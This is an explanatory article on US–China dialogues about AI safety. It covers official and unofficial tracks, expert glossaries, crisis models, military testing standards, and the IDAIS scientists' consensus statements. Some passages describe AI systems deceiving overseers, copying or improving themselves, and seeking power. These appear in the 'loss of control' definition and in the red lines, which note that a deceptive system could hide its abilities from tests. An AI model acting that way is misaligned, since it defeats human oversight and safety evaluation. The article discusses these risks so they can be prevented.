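# How US–China dialogues on AI safety work, and whether official channels must come first

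## Kinds of dialogue between rival governments

US–China dialogues on AI safety are meetings in which Americans and Chinese discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and what their countries might do to prevent it. In some, serving officials speak for their governments, while in others professors, retired diplomats, computer scientists or company staff speak only for themselves. Both kinds cover many of the same topics, including military uses of AI, AI-assisted hacking, the danger that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and the possibility that an advanced system will not do what its developers intended.

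Unofficial US–China meetings on AI began before official ones. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together in neutral countries to discuss AI and national security, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The two governments first held their own AI talks in May 2024, in Geneva. Hass and Edelman (2026), two American members of the expert group, recalled in a recorded conversation, *From Geneva*, that this was the Biden administration's only attempt. During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks, which Tsinghua CISS described as a consensus between the leaders. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"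 dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they settled on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

The experts had no power over either country's AI policy, yet they kept talking for seven years while the governments held only one round of formal talks. The kind of meeting each side held helps explain how this happened and how useful the experts' talks could be in the meantime.

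### Three tracks and a backchannel

Practitioners sort such meetings into numbered "tracks". Track 1 is ordinary diplomacy, in which serving officials speak for their governments. On 20 September 2026, for example, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation in trade talks in New York with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, where the two teams also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, covered the AI discussion in one sentence and did not report what either side said.

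Track 2 means talks between people outside government, who cannot commit a state to anything. In October 2025 former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy. They talked off the record but published their points of agreement in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

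Track 1.5 lies between the two. The talks are unofficial, but some serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with active government and military officials from 2004 to 2019. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that an official attending in a personal capacity can go beyond the government's talking points and try out a half-formed policy idea on the other side before it enters the official process, even though the official returns to the same ministry afterwards.

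*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines back-channel negotiations as official negotiations that the parties conduct in secret, alongside or instead of acknowledged talks. For example, Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, negotiated secretly with the North Vietnamese in Paris while keeping the US ambassador to France and the rest of the State Department out of the talks. Backchannel negotiators tend to be closer to the top leader than regular diplomats are, so they can explore more options and reach a tentative deal sooner.

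### Secrecy and authority

Writers often confuse backchannels with unofficial dialogues because both happen in private. USIP notes that people often call Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks "back channel" diplomacy. *Back Channel Negotiations*, a game theory paper, defines backchannels broadly enough to cover both, as any discreet, non-public effort between parties to tackle an issue. The field has never settled its vocabulary. For USIP's glossary, *Peace Terms*, the compiler hoped to borrow existing definitions but found surprisingly few that specialists agreed on.

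The wide definition of a backchannel is flawed because it sorts meetings by how secret they are and ignores whether anyone authorised them. Job titles don't determine whether a meeting is a backchannel either. Wanis-St. John notes that journalists carried messages between the parties during the Cuban Missile Crisis. These private citizens were part of a backchannel because officials had authorised what they did. A serving colonel who attends a Track 1.5 meeting in a personal capacity has no such authorisation.

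Talks can also gain an official mandate after they have begun. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, made discreet contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and met him over the following years in prisons, hospitals and private homes. Coetsee later told President P. W. Botha, who authorised the conversations, making them official secret talks. Track 2 meetings can become official in the same way once the participants gain the power to make commitments. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as a negotiation between the two leaderships.

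One practical consequence for AI is the risk of a false signal. Officials in Beijing may mistake an American professor's suggestion for an offer from Washington, or officials in Washington may make the same mistake about a Chinese professor's, and believe that the other government has changed its position when it has not. George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, worried about this. More than once, he recalled, he had his diplomats tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track 2 initiative. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, quotes his account.

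This also affects how historical cases should be counted. A backchannel is an official channel because it consists of governments talking to each other, even though they do so in secret. Secret talks have often come before public ones, and classifying backchannels as unofficial would make many of these cases look like evidence that unofficial talks come first. The Oslo talks should be counted as unofficial until the negotiators gained their mandate, and as official after that.

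Track 2 meetings and backchannels also differ in deniability, a government's freedom to disown what was said in a talk it did not formally join. A government that disowns a Track 2 meeting is usually telling the truth, because it sent nobody. Edelman sees this as one of the format's attractions, since experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Disowning a backchannel requires concealment. When John Major, then British prime minister, told the House of Commons that talking to the Provisional IRA "would turn my stomach", his government had already started secret discussions through intermediaries, as Jones points out. Deniability is less clear in Track 1.5, because a government can say that its official was only giving a personal opinion, but the other side may not believe it.

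Many dialogues also protect individual speakers through the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to keep who-said-what confidential so that people will speak freely. They are less sure about hiding the guest list. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to come, but it may also make the dialogue less credible to outsiders. One compromise they suggest is to publish only some of the names. The rule also makes such talks harder to judge later, because most accounts of what a closed meeting achieved come from participants, who have some interest in its having gone well.

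### What a dialogue can produce

The most common result of these dialogues is a better understanding of the other side. American organisers of the nuclear dialogue wanted to learn what China's priorities were, which subjects its officials and experts would not discuss, and why. They did not expect the answers to determine US policy, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the Hawaii institute that co-ran the talks. At one round of Track 2 nuclear talks, the Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants said it would not, and that they were convinced China could win with conventional forces, two American delegates told Reuters in a report carried by The Express Tribune. Such answers are useful, but they are only as reliable as the speakers' knowledge of their leaders' thinking, and they do not bind those leaders.

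Experts can also work out shared terms. Two delegations may agree that humans should keep "control" of a weapon but mean different things by the word, and translation can hide the difference. According to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, past expert exchanges have clarified terminology, reviewed case studies and run simulations, and the simulations were especially valuable. Guest and colleagues suggest that just having experts write a glossary together may help the two sides get used to cooperating.

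Track 2 meetings also produce draft ideas for governments. Edelman, who has worked in government, says that officials do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every issue, and rely on outside specialists to scope out options. Getting these ideas to governments is difficult. Organisers try to do so by inviting retired senior officials, whom their old colleagues still trust, and by sending governments confidential briefings or memos. Sometimes participants later take part in the official talks themselves. Some of the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had earlier attended Track 2 meetings on the same subject. Jones doubts that those meetings caused the deal, but he is certain that they helped the officials to know one another's concerns before they negotiated.

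Any of the formats can produce a joint statement, and its significance depends on who signed it. The 2025 text on the digital economy records what a group of former officials and experts agreed to. If two presidents issued the same text, every ministry in both capitals would know what its leader had accepted.

Only governments can make a commitment on behalf of a state. *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, by Wanis-St. John, attributes both this limit of Track 2 and its main advantage to the participants' lack of official status. They can leave rigid government positions behind, but what they say has "little, if any, binding quality". Track 1 talks can produce a commitment, and so can a backchannel, because its members have a mandate. A Track 1.5 meeting cannot, however senior the officials who attend it, as long as they are there in a personal capacity.

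Only governments can also set up a working line of communication between states. In November 2026 Bessent said that the two countries had agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). (He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also convenes the Track 2 talks on the digital economy.) For this to work, each government has to name an office that will answer, allow it to share information that might otherwise stay secret, and have someone at the top who will act on a warning. Scholars cannot arrange any of this, though they keep up their own contacts, and both USIP and NTI value unofficial talks as a way to stay in touch when official relations break down. But a scholar who receives a warning from a friend in Beijing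 still has to find an official in Washington willing to listen.

### How close the experts stand to their governments

At unofficial (Track 2) meetings between the United States and China, the Chinese delegation usually has closer ties to its government than the American one does. The nuclear dialogue had two Chinese partner organisations. According to Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association with the Foreign Ministry. The American side also had a government link, since Pacific Forum worked with the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, but most American think tanks have no parent ministry.

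Recent meetings show the same imbalance. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts held a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), one of the three hosts was China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which also runs the venue. In August, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks held a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with a group of Americans that included the Asia Society, a private body. The summary in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) names no US agency.

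State and research overlap even more in AI. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in safety dialogues to have closer government ties, on average, than American participants, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of advanced models (as of 2023) funded by both the central and city governments. They think it arguably has no equivalent in the United States. This evidence is indirect, since it does not count who attended which meeting, but there is a precedent. At the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

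Specialists call the trade-off between participants' connections to the state and their independence from it the "Autonomy Dilemma". Well-connected participants can get an idea heard at home, but they may have few new ones and may slide into reciting official positions. Independent participants think more freely, but officials may neither know nor trust them. Organisers can try to balance the two kinds within one delegation. In US–China talks, the Chinese members are often better connected than the American members and less free to depart from policy.

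This makes each side hard for the other to interpret. When a Chinese scholar floats a proposal, the Americans have to work out whether a ministry has cleared it. A cleared proposal matters more than its unofficial setting implies, while a scholar who raises one without clearance may be taking a risk. To Chinese listeners, an American who was a senior official five years ago may sound authoritative but have no influence on the present administration, or may belong to the party that lost the last election.

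### The question of order

Organisers of the unofficial dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons hoped their talks would help bring about official ones. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Brookings explained that its team and Tsinghua's had kept their work discreet partly so that their governments could gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Pacific Forum lists the same hope among the essential goals of the nuclear dialogue, which the American side suspended in 2019 after about fifteen years.

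One view is that unofficial talks on AI achieve little until the two governments have a credible official channel, because without one nobody in authority is waiting for the results. The other is that unofficial talks can be useful before such a channel exists, and can even help create one.

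## Talks between policy experts since 2019

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began with a request after a special session on AI at the July 2019 World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. People from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled the request in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round took place that October. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) names Fu and John Allen, a retired American general, as the dialogue's founders.

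Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks from the Brookings side, gave two reasons for them. In the late 2010s, after breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. The two countries said little to each other about it, so each might build up its forces because it had misread the other. Meserole and his colleagues also believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the United States and the Soviet Union and later reached other countries, and they hoped norms for AI could spread the same way.

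According to Brookings, the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, have funded the work. The teams have met in Munich, Dubai and elsewhere, and online during the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count fourteen rounds up to June 2026, about two a year.

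Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, has led the American team in recent years. Its members have included Hass, Edelman and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Xiao described a pool of nearly thirty Chinese experts who contribute to the project even when they can't attend, and who hold their own meetings between rounds. She and Zhu consider the group itself a result of the project, because China previously had no settled community of scholars working on military AI.

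For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole thought this reduced the pressure on participants, since nobody had to worry about how a remark would look in print. He also valued the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings, because they let participants get to know one another before the pandemic forced the talks online.

Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. If serving officials attended, some rounds came close to Track 1.5, although the organisers have always called the dialogue Track 2. Xiao and Zhu do not name the departments or say what they did with the reports.

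### Memos, scenarios and two glossaries

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos explaining how each understood the topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. He worried that if American planners believed their Chinese counterparts didn't understand how unreliable AI can be, they would expect China to field AI weapons without proper safeguards. They might then drop their own safeguards to keep up. Chinese planners could reason the same way about the Americans. Each team learned from the memos that the other knew about the dangers, and in Meserole's view this gave them an answer to people at home who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. He did not give an example of a decision that changed as a result.

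Schneider's scenarios had a different purpose, to get the participants away from their prepared remarks. The first were simple hypotheticals about accidents with AI-enabled weapons or about AI-generated disinformation. She wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident, so nobody had to begin by defending their own side. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for an early scenario involving nuclear weapons, and found that it was. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in games about a war that escalates because of an AI system's mistake. Xiao and Zhu list other cases, including autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

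The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and their choice of subjects showed which dangers worried each team most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, recalled the players repeatedly insisting that humans had to stay in control. This is some evidence that the experts share a fear of runaway escalation, but much weaker evidence of how commanders would behave under attack, because the players were scholars in a hotel conference room.

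Participants also disagreed about the technology. Hass had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. At the 2025 webinar, Lu said he personally doubted current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said Chinese scientists argued fiercely about the question. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more. A government that thinks it has AGI may let the system make decisions about war, even if it is not AGI.

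The best-known product of the dialogue is a pair of glossaries, one from each side. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains definitions that the American experts compiled, many of them from US government publications. The Chinese experts wrote their own, beginning with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The two glossaries differ even on basic words. The Chinese text divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, while the American text instead separates lethal from non-lethal weapons.

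Some of the American definitions are precise enough to debate. "Meaningful human control" of a weapon requires that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon has been tested and its operators trained. An "existential risk" is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. This threshold is low, since the phrase usually means human extinction or something close to it. "Loss of control" covers situations in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

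The teams have kept adding terms. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed twenty terms related to AI risk. Each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They returned to "loss of control" in Dubai that November, where more than thirty people also discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

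Participants disagree about how much the glossaries achieved. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 that the two sides had reached "consensus on 25 terms" but still differed over how to separate autonomy from intelligence. China Daily reported that Kahl described the result as a shared glossary. But Brookings explains that when the teams discussed the first six terms in February 2024, they compared definitions from their own governments' agencies and did not look for a common one. The published texts fit the Brookings account, so the consensus may have been about which terms needed defining.

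Parallel definitions can still be useful. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the Chinese list, said the aim was to find out where the two sides see risks differently and why. A single compromise definition could have hidden those differences. The five official nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion, which Xiao found encouraging. Governments backed that project, however, while the American AI glossary carries a warning that its definitions are unofficial and that government policy will override them.

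### A model of an AI crisis

The experts have also tried to decide which military uses of AI the two governments should deal with first. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, proposed a method, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS each wrote a reply. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's use of an AI system (initiation). The system then does something (action) that causes harm (effect), and the injured country decides how to react (response). If that country responds with AI-enabled weapons, these can also fail and start the cycle again.

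Sisson then asks how two governments could rank the possible causes. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause one, although they would miss those that nobody had foreseen. Or they could begin with the systems closest to deployment, but they would then have to predict how fast the technology will develop. She thinks all three methods are flawed and none is clearly best. Sun would combine them, starting with systems that are nearly ready and watching for immature ones that suddenly advance.

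Kahl explains in his reply why any agreement would be hard to check. A drone that runs AI software looks much like one that doesn't, and the same software may run on military and civilian networks. An inspector who saw enough to be sure would also learn military secrets. He therefore suggests steps worth taking even without inspections. The two militaries could tell each other about exercises with drone swarms, and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system does something its operators did not intend. They could exchange their principles for testing such systems without handing over code. They could also promise not to fake messages on each other's crisis lines and agree on ways to verify a caller's voice. Many of these are confidence-building measures, modest steps that make each side less likely to misread the other without limiting either side's forces.

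Sun warns that "human control" can be a formality that offers little protection, as when an officer approves whatever the machine recommends with no real chance to intervene. He would require close human control for nuclear weapons and lethal targeting but accept more automation in logistics and some surveillance. But he thinks technical measures will not hold without political trust. Xiao goes further and argues that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path. She describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and gives American export controls as an example.

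The 2026 CISS report collects essays by Chinese members only, so it shows what they want but not what the Americans have accepted. Sun proposes that the two countries extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and that Track 2 participants start by working on the definitions. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao recommends stronger communication about major AI incidents, partly because governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. The two governments later agreed to set up an incident channel. Officials did not necessarily get the idea from the experts, because it was not unique to this group and Kahl had suggested something similar for the military.

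### The Thailand meeting

Another group of experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the first official AI talks in Geneva. The main account is DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The reporter interviewed Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who asked to remain anonymous. The reporter does not name the organisation that convened the meeting.

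An organisation called INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, may have been involved in the Thailand meeting, but the convener's identity remains unconfirmed. That December, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper after almost two years of Track 2 discussion. CNAS published a summary, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), and directs readers to INHR for the full text. The paper's subject matches what the Americans said they hoped to finalise in Thailand, including standards for investigating accidents, but the summary never mentions Thailand. The Thailand meeting was probably separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since the anonymous official spoke of international as well as American experts.

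This group also began with principles and definitions. Shanahan joined around 2020, when the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions. For example, the Americans would say "system", while the Chinese term was translated as "platform".

A role-play then shifted the group's attention to testing. In it, one invented country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot, and the first country insists that its algorithm made a mistake. The players realised that, amid tensions like those between the United States and China, nobody would believe this unless the first country had already shown how it tested its weapons and how it would investigate a failure. The anonymous official, an American, called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who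 had preferred to discuss broad principles.

Neither country is likely to let the other's investigators examine an accident involving its own military. The group therefore worked on standards for an investigation that each country would carry out itself but that the other could trust. The standards were meant to ensure that someone found the cause and that the weapon involved stayed out of service until its owner had fixed the problem.

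The white paper lists 22 practices. Militaries should test AI systems in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, and keep testing after deployment because new data may change the systems. They should check again for hazards before moving a system to a new setting. The experts also want states to publish parts of their testing procedures and consider standards for investigating serious incidents. Until states have more experience, the experts recommend the precautionary principle, which means going slowly when a new system's effects are unknown or disputed.

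Experts from rival countries were therefore able to agree on a detailed technical text, but there is less evidence that governments listened. The two participants said that the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards. The anonymous official said that former officials like themselves could also debrief old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. These meetings show that the group had access to the Pentagon, but not that the Pentagon changed how it tests weapons.

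### A written consensus on the digital economy

The Track 2 Dialogue on the Digital Economy treats AI as one part of a commercial relationship. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, organised its eighth round, which produced the October 2025 agreement mentioned earlier. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led a group of eight Americans, and Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman, led sixteen Chinese. The Chinese group included Xiao Qian, so the two dialogues share at least one central participant.

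The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the delegates agreed that it does not correspond neatly to what Americans mean by "AI security". They wrote that Americans use that term mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. The two sides could therefore promise to cooperate on *anquan* while having different risks in mind.

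The delegates did not expect the two countries to adopt the same safety rules soon. They thought it more realistic to make evaluation methods interoperable, so that each country could interpret the other's test results, and recommended official talks on AI safety and security focused on this goal. They also wanted a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control that would include leading AI laboratories and safety experts and be shielded from changes in the wider relationship. None of the delegates on the published list came from a leading AI developer, and the text includes a call for AI companies to join future dialogues.

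The boldest recommendation is that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. The text does not explain how either government would detect a violation or prove who was responsible. Other proposals are easier to carry out, such as joint research on AI in healthcare and talks about the quality and ownership of training data.

Because the organisers published the text and the names, outsiders can check what these people agreed to, which is impossible for most Track 2 meetings. But private talks may reveal more about what participants think than a published agreement, which shows what the group could accept. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology who attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told a reporter for KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people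 spoke more candidly there because they did not need to reach a public consensus.

The delegates claimed that Track 2 talks were often the only working venue for serious exchange on these subjects, and they urged their governments to link them formally to official talks in 2026. Seven months later the two presidents agreed to resume their governments' AI dialogue. That sequence is not enough to credit the document, because the leaders were already moving in this direction. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, while the delegates were still in session, and both sides said afterward that they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Sun's essay in the 2026 CISS report.

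### The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue

The China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue has the most obvious connection to political power, at least in Beijing. Its Chinese host is the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the party's foreign relations. The department and the Asia Society brought about forty people to Beijing for the third round on 25 August 2026, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The dialogue began in 2023, and the second round took place in June 2024.

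Global Times describes the Americans who met the Chinese officials there as people from strategic and business circles, and mentions no serving US official. The only American it names is John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board. Brookings' China centre, which is home to the American side of the AI dialogue, is named after him. By Global Times' account, the meeting was Track 1.5 for the Chinese and closer to Track 2 for the Americans.

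The day before the dialogue, Wang Huning, a member of the party's top leadership body, received the American delegates. China Daily (2026) reported that the American side agreed on the need to guard against risks such as those from AI. Access at this level matters because visitors can speak to Wang directly, without going through several layers of bureaucracy. But senior leaders also receive foreign guests to signal goodwill, so the meeting does not prove that he wanted the delegates' views on AI, which may have come up only briefly.

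AI was a small part of the programme. Newsgd, a news site in Guangdong province, lists it between healthcare and food security among the areas where participants called for more cooperation. Global Times quotes a Chinese trade researcher who thought the discussion could help the two sides identify shared interests, and a professor who said such meetings carry workable proposals to decision-makers. Neither describes a proposal on AI. The reports establish who hosted the event and who received the guests. However, they come from Chinese state or party sources, and the summary in MLex draws on the state broadcaster CCTV, so they give the host country's account of what the Americans said.

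### The charge of talking for its own sake

Sceptics ask what these talks are for. Chinese participants hear the question too, and one segment of a Tsinghua CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), is titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" In his Geneva conversation with Hass in the summer of 2026, Edelman said that nobody wanted a conversation for its own sake. When Hass later asked how he would answer people who are cynical about Track 2, Edelman said he hoped experts could offer better ideas, since they have time for long studies that officials lack, and governments can ignore any idea they don't like. He did not claim that experts had better access than diplomats.

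Edelman compared this freedom to that of a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt in part or reject. The comparison slightly overstates Track 2's influence, because governments choose the members of those UN groups and so have a reason to read what they write.

His main argument is that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and does not need mutual trust. The two governments distrust each other, but both worry about an accidental war and about terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons or break into computer systems. This seems to conflict with Xiao's view that rebuilding trust is the only way forward. How much trust the two sides need depends on what they are trying to agree on. A country gains from testing its own weapons properly even if its rival doesn't, so cooperation on testing requires little trust. A promise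 not to use AI against the other side's nuclear command system requires more, because a country that relied on a false promise could lose its ability to retaliate.

Hass and Edelman also ask for patience. After seven years, Hass describes progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden step forward. If he is right, the dialogue is hard to judge from outside, because a project that has stalled for good looks the same as one about to advance. Xiao was more measured at the 2025 webinar. She believed the project had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but admitted that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. Even if both assessments are correct, they don't show whether the talks changed what either government did.

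Others think the talks could do harm. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might reveal what their country's AI systems can do, or spread knowledge that helps others build dangerous ones. The anonymous American at the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their ideas to reach Beijing and an intelligence report might get them there faster. This reasoning makes sense for safety standards that the Americans hope China will copy, but it would be a poor reason to accept careless remarks about an unreleased AI model.

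Participants claim some influence on governments. The same American thought AI would not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track 2 talks, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. Kahl and Shanahan also connect the expert talks with the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. These claims are plausible, but they come from people with a stake in the talks.

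Sarah Beran's account is stronger because she was in government at the time, as the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She is also the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told KPBS that her side used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated over the ideas in formal channels, and the two presidents agreed to restart the talks in 2023.

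Her example is about military communication, not AI, but it shows that governments do sometimes use such meetings. It depended on officials who already knew what they wanted to find out and could negotiate afterwards through formal channels. The White House deliberately sent the idea through a scholar, so it was no longer just the scholar's own, and the episode was closer to a backchannel than to most of what AI experts have done since 2019.

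## Talks between AI scientists and between AI companies

Computer scientists began their own talks in October 2023, four years after the first meeting between Brookings and Tsinghua. The policy experts had mostly discussed weapons and crises. The scientists were more worried about the technology itself, especially advanced systems that people might be unable to control. They also signed a public statement at every meeting, which many Track 2 groups avoid doing.

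Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of these International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell teaches at Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. It started inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

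### Five meetings and five statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The group released its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists nineteen signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions, five were professors at American universities, and most of the others came from Canada and Britain.

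They asked governments to register every AI model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the most advanced ones. They wanted any system that crossed certain "red lines" to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but they didn't define these lines. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

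In Beijing, in March 2024, the scientists supplied the missing definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five:

- **Replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems about as capable as itself.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
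- **Weapons.** No system should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

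The deception line protects the other four, because regulators test for dangerous abilities and a system that could hide them would pass. Some of the wording is vague, since people will disagree about how much power is undue. The line on self-improvement also lets a company use AI to build better AI, as long as people approve the work and take part in it.

To enforce the lines, the signatories suggested that countries adopt matching domestic rules, submit them to an international audit, and get access to global markets only if they pass. About half of the 25 signatories worked in China, including Fu Ying; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's cabinet; the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu; and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from a leading American developer signed.

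The third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), was written in Venice in September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute as co-host. It proposes a procedure for applying the red lines, based on "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

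The Venice text also calls for an international body where national safety authorities would agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. It proposes research into how to verify claims by developers and other states about their AI systems, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. It drops the earlier call for a third of research budgets and proposes only funds that grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending. About a third of the roughly thirty signatories worked in China. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, an American developer; Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist; and a serving official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. No serving American official signed.

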